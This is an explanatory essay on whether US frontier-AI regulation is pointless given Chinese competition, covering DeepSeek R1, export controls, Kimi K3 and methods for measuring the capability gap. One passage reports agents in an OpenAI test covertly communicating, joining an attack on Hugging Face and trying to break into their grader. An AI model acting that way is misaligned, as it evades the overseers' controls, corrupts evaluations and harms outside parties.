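# Can American policy limit the risks of frontier AI while China competes?

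## The argument that China makes American restraint pointless

The United States and China build most of the world's frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. The China argument is a standard reply to proposals in Washington to regulate these models. According to this argument, China will not match American restraint, so holding American developers back is pointless, or even harmful because it gives China the lead.

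The legal scholar Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, finds an early version of the argument in Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing. Zuckerberg had planned to warn that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. By 2025 the argument had become government policy. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, recount that President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order on AI safety reporting soon after taking office, and that the White House later titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". Democrats use the argument too. Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has warned that a country behind China on AI would be behind everywhere.

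Much of the dispute is about how Chinese developers get their models. Developers need computing power, or compute, to train and run AI, and how much they have depends mainly on the number and quality of their advanced chips. American export controls ban or require licenses for the sale abroad of these chips and the equipment for making them. The hardware gap is large. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports a forecast, cited by the American AI company Anthropic, that China's Huawei will reach 4 percent of the total computing capacity of America's Nvidia in 2026. Chinese developers can make up some of the difference by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it picks up some of that model's abilities. Many of them also release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters (the weights)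 so that anyone can download, run and alter the model.

### The four premises

As a slogan the China argument is hard to test. Written out, it has four premises:

1. An American rule slows American developers.
2. China will not slow.
3. The gap is small enough to close.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the risks the rule prevents.

A rule that does not slow American developers cannot make them lose their lead, so its opponents need some other objection. Marcus made roughly this point in July 2026 in *An open letter to David Sacks*, addressed to Trump's recently departed AI adviser. He wrote that China was closing the gap, but not because America had too many AI rules. Abiri goes further and argues that good regulation often speeds innovation up. *Regulate or Compete?*, from the newsletter Navigating AI Risks, gives an example from 1974, when Congress limited what cardholders owed for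 credit card fraud. The payment networks had to cover the losses, and they built some of the first commercial neural networks to detect fraud. But these analogies from other industries don't show that a cap on training runs would not slow American AI developers.

People usually assert without argument that China will not slow down. "They're not gonna slow down on anything," the conservative commentator Scott Jennings said in September 2026, according to Townhall's *Scott Jennings Calls the AI Panic Will Give China the Advantage* (2026). He also wrote that China was speeding ahead with "zero regulation", which is wrong. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require security assessments and algorithm filings, though Abiri notes that regulators dropped a plan for blanket licensing because Beijing wanted to support the industry. China regulates mostly for political control, and it may still refuse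 to slow its best developers for America's sake.

If China would slow too, America does not have to choose between acting alone and not acting, and the problem becomes verifying that each side does what it promised. China might also slow without deciding to. If its developers rely heavily on American research and models, slowing American development would slow theirs. A scholar of international relations writing in Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) asserts that this would happen. The blogger mtslive, in *America First*, thinks it plausible for open models but calls the idea speculation.

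The gap is how many months later the best Chinese model reaches the same measured capability as the best American model. In June 2026, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months (Moriarty 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). If the lead is eight months and China neither slows down nor borrows from American work, a rule that delays American developers once, by two months, leaves a lead of six. A rule that makes them permanently 10 percent slower shortens the lead by 1.2 months a year, and the gap closes after 80 months. These estimates are crude because, if AI speeds up the building of better AI, early months are worth more than late ones. When the gap is long compared with the delay a rule causes, that rule does not forfeit the lead. *Regulate or Compete?* judged in 2023 that America had room to spare, partly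 because export controls all but guaranteed that China would lack the chips for the next generation of models, but that confidence now looks misplaced.

A small gap can also be an argument for keeping safety rules. Abiri points out that giving them up for speed makes sense only if the extra lead lasts, and he cites figures in which the performance difference between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If leads shrink that fast whatever Washington does, deregulation gains very little. A short lead could still matter enormously if it came at the right moment, but that depends on what one thinks the leader could do with it.

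The argument also depends on the premise that falling behind China would do more harm than the rule would prevent. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an essay against AI safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI. If he is wrong, the first three premises can all be true and the United States should still adopt the rule, because it would be better off even after falling behind.

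The claim that a rule is pointless needs different premises from the claim that it is harmful. A rule is harmful only if all four premises hold. It is pointless if the danger would arrive from China anyway, which requires that China keeps developing frontier AI, is close behind, and can produce the same danger. American agencies try to settle the factual parts with intelligence estimates, which are judgements about a foreign capability or plan that draw on secret and public information. Chinese intentions are harder to establish because Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque. Abiri says scholars have to infer intent from public messaging and successive revisions of the rules.

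### Which risks depend on who leads

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Its September 2026 report, as summarised by Business Standard, described other foreign actors, some of them in China, Russia and Iran, using Claude for hacking, surveillance and fraud. The American lead did not prevent this misuse, because the attackers were using an American model. Protection depends on the safeguards around the model, which an American rule can strengthen. But attackers can switch to an open-weight model once somebody publishes one with the same abilities, so an American rule protects against misuse only for roughly as long as open-weight models lag behind.

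A developer's own system can also act without authorization. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) that were supposed to work in isolation found an unauthorized way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA*. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, citing an investigation by the evaluation group METR, adds that the agents tried to break into the program that was grading them. A longer American lead would not have prevented any of this. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, whether humans lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it and whether the developer will hold it back when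 something looks wrong. Who leads matters indirectly, because the leading developer is the first to encounter each new dangerous ability, and some developers are more careful than others.

A rival state's use of its own AI is the risk that does depend on the American lead. No American safety rule binds the Chinese military or police, so the main protection is to be ahead, or at least not far behind. But this risk depends less on the lead than talk of a race implies, because a government can do a lot of damage with the second-best model. Arbel and Tokson note that Russia and Ukraine both deploy drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission, and neither country leads in frontier AI.

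### Which American policies slow development

The premise that rules slow American developers is true of only some policies. The analyst Stein-Perlman (2023) sorted policies by whether they do so in *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*. The table follows his sorting, with a few qualifications added.

| Policy | Effect on American developers | Effect on foreign developers |
|---|---|---|
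| Reporting of incidents and of training runs | Little or none | None |
| Clearer liability for harms | Little directly; may prompt longer testing | None |
| Security for model weights, limits on publishing research | Some cost and inconvenience | Slows them |
| Export controls on chips | No direct brake on research | Slows them |
| Strong limits on large training runs | Slows them | None, unless they depend on American progress |

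On this sorting, the China argument does not apply to incident reporting, and it favours security for model weights, which denies rivals a shortcut. It does apply to limits on large training runs and to Amodei's proposed speed limits on AI that improves AI, and it applies most strongly to an outright halt. *The Ming Mistake*, by the blogger thelasikdoc, describes a bill of that kind, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive ability across a broad range of tasks, and it would pause advanced development until a new federal department wrote the rules.

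Stein-Perlman counts liability among the measures that need not slow anyone, but Arbel and Tokson value it because it gives developers a reason to take time over testing. Both can be right if the extra testing takes only a few weeks. A rule that requires what the leading companies already do doesn't slow them, but, as Stein-Perlman concedes, it doesn't improve safety much either, apart from binding their less careful competitors.

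For rules that do slow development, he asks how much the rule would slow America relative to everyone else, and how bad that would be. The answers depend on factors such as how far behind China is, how well export controls work, whether a company could move abroad to escape the rule, and whether it would be better to keep the lead now and use it to slow down later. In 2023 he guessed that the United States should avoid slowing its leading labs much, because he thought them a lot safer than the leading Chinese ones. He said he would change his mind if he learned that foreign labs were further behind than he believed, or that the American ones were less safe. The Hugging Face break-in has since provided some evidence that American labs are less safe than he thought, which is a reason for restraint.

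### Four positions

Sacks, Trump and Senator Ted Cruz hold that restraint is self-defeating. They accept all four premises, at least for substantial rules. Cruz argued in 2025 that America beats China by out-innovating it, not by burdening developers with European-style regulation. Vice President Vance has said that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Sacks likes to cite Ming China, a parallel that thelasikdoc retells: the Ming court ended the voyages of the world's greatest fleet in 1433, and Europe took the sea lanes.

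Others want America to secure its lead first and practice restraint second. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the United States and China would set up some protocol for AI safety, and that this was possible only because America was ahead, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026). Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues for the same priority at greater length. It says democracies must lead and must defend their advantage in compute, because the Chinese Communist Party is the regime most able to use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule. People in this camp share Sacks's fear of a Chinese lead, but unlike him they think policy can widen the American lead and then give up part of it for safety. Amodei's proposal for pacing, or deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up, is based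 on this idea.

A group of mostly academic writers argue that racing is itself the danger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, identify three risks: the United States could lose, the contest could set off a war, or humans could lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all fields. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to build it. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe the contest as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. The usual picture is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their numerical example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds, and a 20 percent chance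 that China will build one if America does not, which would be just as bad as losing control. On those numbers, racing is the smaller risk. If the estimate for China were below 10 percent, restraint would be the smaller risk, so America's decision depends on what it believes about China's plans.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, turn this reasoning into a formal model. A leader and a laggard each choose to race or to pause, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. They set the value of winning safely at 1. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W runs from 0 (the winner gains no special advantage) to 1 (winner takes all). An uncontrolled superintelligence harms both sides by an amount C, which can be greater than 1. The model also includes the size of the leader's advantage and uncertainty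 about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

If C is low and the two sides are close, both race. If C is high enough, both pause out of self-interest. At intermediate levels, in some cases both would pause if they trusted each other, and in others the leader pauses while the laggard races. Above some level of C, a country does better to pause even while its rival races, so even certainty that China won't slow down isn't enough to make American restraint irrational.

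Nobody knows C, and Roussel and colleagues think there is currently limited room for a moratorium. Their preprint also considers only racing or a complete pause, so it is little help in judging a testing rule that delays developers by a few weeks. W is easier to see in public debate. The New Indian Express observes that Trump and Bessent set W at its maximum, where agreement is hardest, when Trump says whoever wins AI wins and Bessent says nothing else would matter if China took the lead.

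Arbel and Tokson think that the Chinese threat is overstated. They argue that the AI race has no finish line and that rivals can copy a leader's advances. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. They admit that some leads have lasted for decades, in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines, but those rest on factories and know-how that are much harder to copy than an algorithm. In Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* (2023), the journalist Robert Wright considered a Chinese conquest of America far less plausible than an America that AI throws into chaos while a more cautious China stays stable. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, is less dismissive. He agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but says nobody has shown how a marginal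 advantage on a frontier model turns into military domination, when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter.

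## How DeepSeek R1 surprised Washington in January 2025

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou that grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose language model. On 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, it released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason through a problem before answering. Both are open-weight. Within days DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in more than 120 countries, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent. After that, it was much easier to believe that China was close behind the United States in AI.

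### What DeepSeek released

V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) claimed performance comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models of the time.

R1 added a second stage of training, which Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1*. They started with questions whose answers a computer could check, mostly in mathematics, code and science. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a program scored them by comparing the final answer with the correct one or by running the code against tests. Training then made the model more likely to produce attempts like those that beat their group's average. R1-Zero, a first version trained with this method alone, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics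 competition for high school students. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training to produce R1.

R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME, against 79.2 for o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. It was behind o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5 against 75.7) and well behind on a test of factual recall (30.1 against 47.0), and it could not use tools such as a search engine or a calculator. DeepSeek tested R1 itself but took o1's scores from OpenAI's publications, because o1 was hard to access from mainland China. Both models are now obsolete, but o1 was then the standard for reasoning models.

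In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei suspected that R1 got so much attention partly because it was the first model to show users its reasoning, whereas o1 showed only the answer. He thought V3 was the real innovation and that people should have noticed it a month earlier.

### What the $6 million paid for

The training cost quoted in January 2025, about $6 million, was for V3. DeepSeek had used 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H800 chips, which at an assumed rent of $2 an hour came to $5.576 million. It said this excluded earlier research and test runs. DeepSeek gave no figure for R1 until September 2025, when it reported a cost of $294,000 in a *Nature* paper, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* notes that this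 was in addition to the cost of V3.

Neither figure covers the cost of building a company that could make these models. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip industry, estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion.

| Figure | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million (DeepSeek) | Final training of V3, at rental prices | Earlier research, test runs, staff |
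| $294,000 (DeepSeek) | Turning V3 into R1, including R1-Zero and the example data | V3 itself, experiments on a smaller model |
| About $1.6 billion (SemiAnalysis, estimate) | Servers, some of them shared with High-Flyer | $944 million in operating costs |

Amodei objected to the popular comparison between DeepSeek's millions and the billions that American companies spend, because it sets one training run against a whole company's budget. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, he wrote, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and he judged V3 to be somewhat worse than the American models. From this, he reckoned that a model eight times cheaper than its year-old American counterparts would have been on trend. Even if the true rate were half that fourfold guess, V3 would look like a good result rather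 than an extraordinary one.

Outsiders can't fully check DeepSeek's cost figure. The cost depends on how many parameters V3 has and how much data DeepSeek trained it on, and someone who downloads the model can count only the parameters.

### Who was surprised

Trump called the release a wake-up call. In the first days, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked whether DeepSeek was really as powerful as it claimed and passed on a suggestion that China might be lying, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). By July, he was saying that the intelligence agencies had been "caught off guard", had done a "crappy job" of tracking China's progress, and still had little penetration of Chinese technology companies, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI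 models*.

Katrina Mulligan, a former defence and intelligence official, runs OpenAI's national security partnerships. She told a conference in June 2025 that her team had briefed senior officials, including some from the National Security Council and the Department of Energy, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. OpenAI told them it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. DeepSeek caught up five months later, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

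The estimate of a four-to-six-month lead was right, but if Mulligan's account is accurate, OpenAI had not expected a Chinese lab to be the first to catch up. An official who heard the estimate and pictured Google or Anthropic in second place would still have been astonished in January.

### The signs beforehand

A good deal of evidence was available before R1 came out:

- In 2021 High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, before the export controls of 2022, according to SemiAnalysis figures relayed by Wccftech's *AI Markets Were Deceived to Believe in DeepSeek Low Training Costs*.
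- From 2023 Chinese media ran glowing profiles of DeepSeek that described its large new office and its aim of building human-level AI. The Cipher Brief adds that SemiAnalysis had also been writing about the company's abilities.
- During 2024 DeepSeek's researchers published both the training method they later used for R1 and an earlier model, V2, on which they had tested the main design ideas of V3.
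- In autumn 2024 some Pentagon employees were reportedly already using DeepSeek's chatbot.
- In December 2024 the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* mentioned an "R1 series" of reasoning models, whose abilities the company had partly transferred to V3.

"DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" deserved more notice than it got. It showed, a month before R1 came out, that DeepSeek had a strong base model and a working reasoning model. Amodei thought that producing R1 from V3 had probably been very cheap, so a specialist who read the report in December could have guessed that a model like R1 was coming.

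Outsiders can't say for certain whether the agencies failed to collect the information, to interpret it, or to pay attention to it, because what the agencies knew is mostly classified. The Cipher Brief infers from the surprise of senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations that nobody had properly warned them. That is plausible, though officials sometimes ignore the warnings they get.

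The best clues to R1's abilities were public, so a failure to collect intelligence can't explain much of the surprise about them. It may explain why Washington didn't know how many chips DeepSeek had or how it got them. Interpreting the clues was harder than it looks in hindsight, partly because China has many AI companies. Even OpenAI, which understood reasoning models better than any government analyst, failed to foresee that a Chinese lab would get there first.

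Inattention seems the best explanation for the surprise. The Cipher Brief's article says that most intelligence resources still go to traditional security threats, and that analysts face heavy bureaucratic hurdles before they can talk to American companies, because their agencies treat such conversations as intelligence collection. The article is arguing for more resources for this work, which may colour its account, but Warner's diagnosis is similar. In Newsio's *Terrifying* (December 2025), he says the agencies concentrate on foreign governments and militaries, and have seriously expanded their spying on AI, chips and biotechnology only in the past two or three years. He cites a similar surprise, an advanced chip that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produced despite the export controls.

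Senator Budd's *Letter to CIO DoD RE DeepSeek on Pentagon work devices* (2025) cites press reports that the White House was reviewing R1's effect on national security by 28 January, and that the Pentagon blocked the chatbot after staff had used it for days. Anyone could download R1 and test it, so the government did not need spies to answer Warner's question about whether the model was really that powerful. But open weights do not reveal what the Chinese state does with a model. Six months later, Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a Silicon Valley think tank, still saw a huge gap in American understanding of how far China had used DeepSeek for military and intelligence purposes.

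### Did R1 show that export controls had failed?

Many people thought R1 showed that export controls were not working. The United States had restricted chip sales to China since 2022, and a Chinese company had matched OpenAI's o1 anyway. Mike Kuiken, a member of the commission that advises Congress on China's economy and security, suggested to The Washington Times that controls push engineers towards new solutions. DeepSeek's own work gives this some support. The company used Nvidia's H800, which has the same computing power as the better-known H100. But SemiAnalysis notes that the H800 has less network bandwidth, so data moves between chips more slowly. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that hid most of this delay by letting the chips compute while they exchanged data. However, any lab that trains across thousands of chips has a reason to do the same, with or without export controls.

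Some members of Congress drew the opposite lesson. Representative John Moolenaar called for stronger controls, and Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut off cooperation with China on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeepSeek arrival*.

Amodei gave the fullest argument for keeping the controls, which by his reasoning were more important after R1 than before it. When training becomes more efficient, he wrote, companies spend the same money or more and get a better model, so an efficient Chinese lab with a million chips is more dangerous than an inefficient one. He also argued that R1 had appeared at an unusual moment, when reasoning training was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and several companies could afford that. He expected this to end as budgets for reasoning training grew to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. AI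 smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips, and he thought it would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, but they could hardly hide a hundred billion dollars' worth.

The chips DeepSeek says it used are evidence against the claim that R1 proved the export controls useless. DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and R1 on 512. The 2022 rules allowed the H800, and Washington banned its sale to China only in October 2023. Nvidia has confirmed that DeepSeek's H800s arrived before the ban took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. DeepSeek could keep using them after the ban, and they were still good enough to train a leading model more than a year later. R1 showed that the 2022 rules had let through a chip nearly as good as the one they banned.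 It came too early to show much about the stricter 2023 rules.

The same delay weakens part of Amodei's case. He wrote that DeepSeek's reported stock of 50,000 chips, a mixture of H100s, H800s and the weaker H20s, showed that the controls were working, since otherwise DeepSeek would have had only H100s. But he also wrote that DeepSeek was not substantially shorter of resources than American companies. If so, the controls had not yet held it back much. The mixture might also include smuggled chips. SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H100s, which Washington had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Nvidia said DeepSeek had complied fully with the rules, and DeepSeek's account of its training runs doesn't establish what other chips it owned.

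Amodei's remaining argument is a forecast that export controls would matter more as old chip stocks wore out and training runs grew. That seems reasonable, but R1 couldn't confirm it. If he was right, the gap between American and Chinese AI should have widened over the following years.

Amodei also had a commercial interest, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and a rule that denies DeepSeek chips helps Anthropic whether or not it improves national security. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* unkindly summed up his position as a preference for all-powerful American-owned AI over Chinese-owned AI. He insisted that the controls were not a way to avoid competition. His claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well ahead of V3 rested partly on Anthropic's internal tests, which outsiders can't check. But the dates of the chip deliveries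 don't depend on his word, because Nvidia, which makes its money by selling chips, confirmed them.

### How far behind was DeepSeek?

R1 proved that at least one Chinese lab could reproduce a leading American result within months, with chips it already had, so China was not years behind. Measuring the gap from this episode is much harder because the result depends on which models one compares.

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, four months before R1, but the version in DeepSeek's comparison is dated 17 December, about five weeks before R1. Release dates can also mislead, because a lab may have a model for some time before the public does. Mulligan's five months start from a briefing held before OpenAI had released any version of o1. For V3, Amodei compared training dates and concluded that it came close to American models seven to ten months older.

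R1 may have made the gap between American and Chinese models look smaller than it usually was. Amodei argues that a new training method is cheap to copy at first, so competing models perform similarly for a while. People also pay more attention to a rival when it does unusually well, and Washington held no hearings on the Chinese models that disappointed. Reproducing o1 was also easier than inventing it, since DeepSeek already knew that a reasoning model could work. *DeepSeek-R1* also acknowledges that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says DeepSeek did not include these on purpose.

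The episode is also weak evidence that American restraint lets China catch up, because DeepSeek did so while no federal rule capped the size of American training runs. The effect of future rules depends heavily on which estimate of the American lead is right. A testing requirement that delayed American developers by two months would use up less than a third of a lead of seven to ten months, but more than all of a lead of five weeks.

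## Kimi K3 and the measurement of the gap between Chinese and American models

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, placed it third in the world on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. The title of Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) was typical of the reaction. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model this good until early 2027. By mid-September K3 was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

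K3 fell from third to ninth in those two months because other developers released higher-scoring models, not because it got worse. The fall is a poor measure of how far behind K3 is, since a few points can move a model several places. In July, K3 scored 57, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) notes that these top three were within three points of each other. The older Claude Opus 4.8 was one point below K3. OpenAI alone took three places on the index that month because it released GPT-5.6 in three versions.

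Whether K3 led or trailed American models also depended on the test. In front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), human judges rated it above every other model, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. But on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it got about 39 percent right, while some American models scored close to 90, according to The Decoder.

### Turning scores into months

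The research group Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch calculates the gap on any given day like this:

1. Take the score of the best Chinese model released by that day.
2. Find the last date on which the best American model was no better. Scores within one point count as equal.
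3. Count the months between the two dates.

Take Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, which scored 145.05 and came out on 6 November 2025. The first American model to beat that score by more than a point was OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.76 and came out on 16 April 2025. From April 16 to November 6 is 204 days, so the gap was 6.7 months. (Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had a slightly higher score than K2 Thinking, 145.28, but this gives the same answer.)

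The measured gap depends a lot on the date chosen. Another Alibaba model had already scored 145.26 on 25 July 2025, 100 days after o3, which makes the gap 3.3 months. (Epoch reports a minimum of four months, so its chart probably uses slightly different scores or dates.) No Chinese model did noticeably better over the next three and a half months, and the gap doubled.

A cruder method converts points into months. Epoch AI finds that the best American score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and an estimate with an earlier starting date gives about 15. At these rates, a one-point gain takes 0.80 to 0.86 months, or roughly 25 days. On 6 November 2025 the best American model on the index was GPT-5 Pro, with 150.34 points. It led K2 Thinking by 5.3 points, or 4.2 to 4.5 months. Twelve days later Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.99 and widened the gap to 8.9 points,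 or 7.2 to 7.7 months.

American models improve in jumps, so in twelve days the gap in points can grow by three months' worth of progress, while the gap in dates grows by only twelve days. A Chinese model that comes out shortly before a jump looks almost level with the frontier, then half a year behind shortly afterwards. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for K2 Thinking runs from 142.8 to 147.0, so the error could be more than a month and a half in either direction.

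On the Artificial Analysis index, the first method puts K3 only two to seven weeks behind Anthropic's Fable 5, the first American model to score higher, which came out in June. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* accordingly put the gap at a couple of weeks. It quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who thought K3 had overturned the conventional view that China was six to eight months behind. But the blogger thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch's index was exactly on the Chinese trend line. If that score is right, K3 was about as good as earlier Chinese progress predicted, and people were surprised mainly because they had not been following the trend.

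### Why the published estimates differ

Two government bodies also publish estimates of the gap. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking ability for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Department of Commerce, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro across five subjects. CAISI (2026) also calculated how far behind V4 Pro would be based on DeepSeek's own figures.

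| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Best Chinese and best American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, on tests CAISI chose | About 8 months |
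| DeepSeek's own scores, May 2026 | The same model, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |

Epoch's seven-month figure is an average over three years, including the long period before May 2024 when no Chinese model had matched GPT-4 and the gap reached 14 months. The four-month figure covers only 2026 and compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. Epoch says the two gaps are similar because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the Chinese model Qwen3-Max is closed, and OpenAI has published open-weight models.

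Epoch also says that open-weight models have been eight points behind on average in 2026. At 14 points a year, that would be nearly seven months, not four. If Epoch dates this lag the same way as the Chinese lag, the jumps explain part of the difference. When a new American model comes out, the gap in points widens at once by the model's full margin, but the months of lag for that margin are counted from the release date.

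AISI measured the gap in hacking ability. On 70 tests of narrow hacking skills, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out 4.3 months earlier, according to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which puts it five to eight months behind. The gap was somewhat larger on longer exercises, where a model has to attack a simulated network. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months, so Chinese models have been catching up at hacking.

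CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, weighting its five subjects equally, and compares the Chinese model with the American trend. On the published scale, where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were more than twelve times as high. The American model closest to V4 Pro in score was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

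The British and American results for V4 Pro are fairly close, and AISI's lower range comes from GLM-5.2, a newer model. In 2025 CAISI had also reported that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, security and cost. That November it judged K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model so far but still behind the leading American models. By 2026 the cost result had changed, and V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

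The two institutes tested K3 together and published the results a week after its release in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They did not estimate its lag in months, but K3 was clearly behind. They asked models to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) for 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The most capable models took full control, meaning they could run any code, for 20 flaws on average, while K3 did so for none. Fortune had described K3 as on a level with Mythos, Anthropic's most restricted model, but these results don't support that for hacking. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for the shortfall.

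Some estimates express the gap as a difference in test scores rather than in months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026). That figure can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores on the test are rising.

### Where the estimates can go wrong

A developer can raise a model's score by training it on published test questions, or similar ones, without making it much more useful. Private tests partly guard against this. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on a public set of graduate-level science questions, scoring 90 percent to Opus's 91. It trailed by more on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language (44 percent to 60), and on a mostly private set of abstract puzzles (46 percent to 63).

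This looks suspicious, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained to the test. The private tests measure different skills, and some of the public ones are now so easy that strong and weaker models score nearly the same. Developers also choose which results to publish, whereas CAISI committed to its tests beforehand. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for K3. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them, though it was behind Sol on the Artificial Analysis index. But *Kimi K3* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that K3 also came second on a fully private test of office work, just behind Fable 5, which training to the test can't easily explain.

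Public indexes also miss models that developers have not released. The July rankings left out Mythos, as RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, points out, and Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too. What matters is how long each side keeps a finished model to itself:

true gap = measured gap + American delay − Chinese delay

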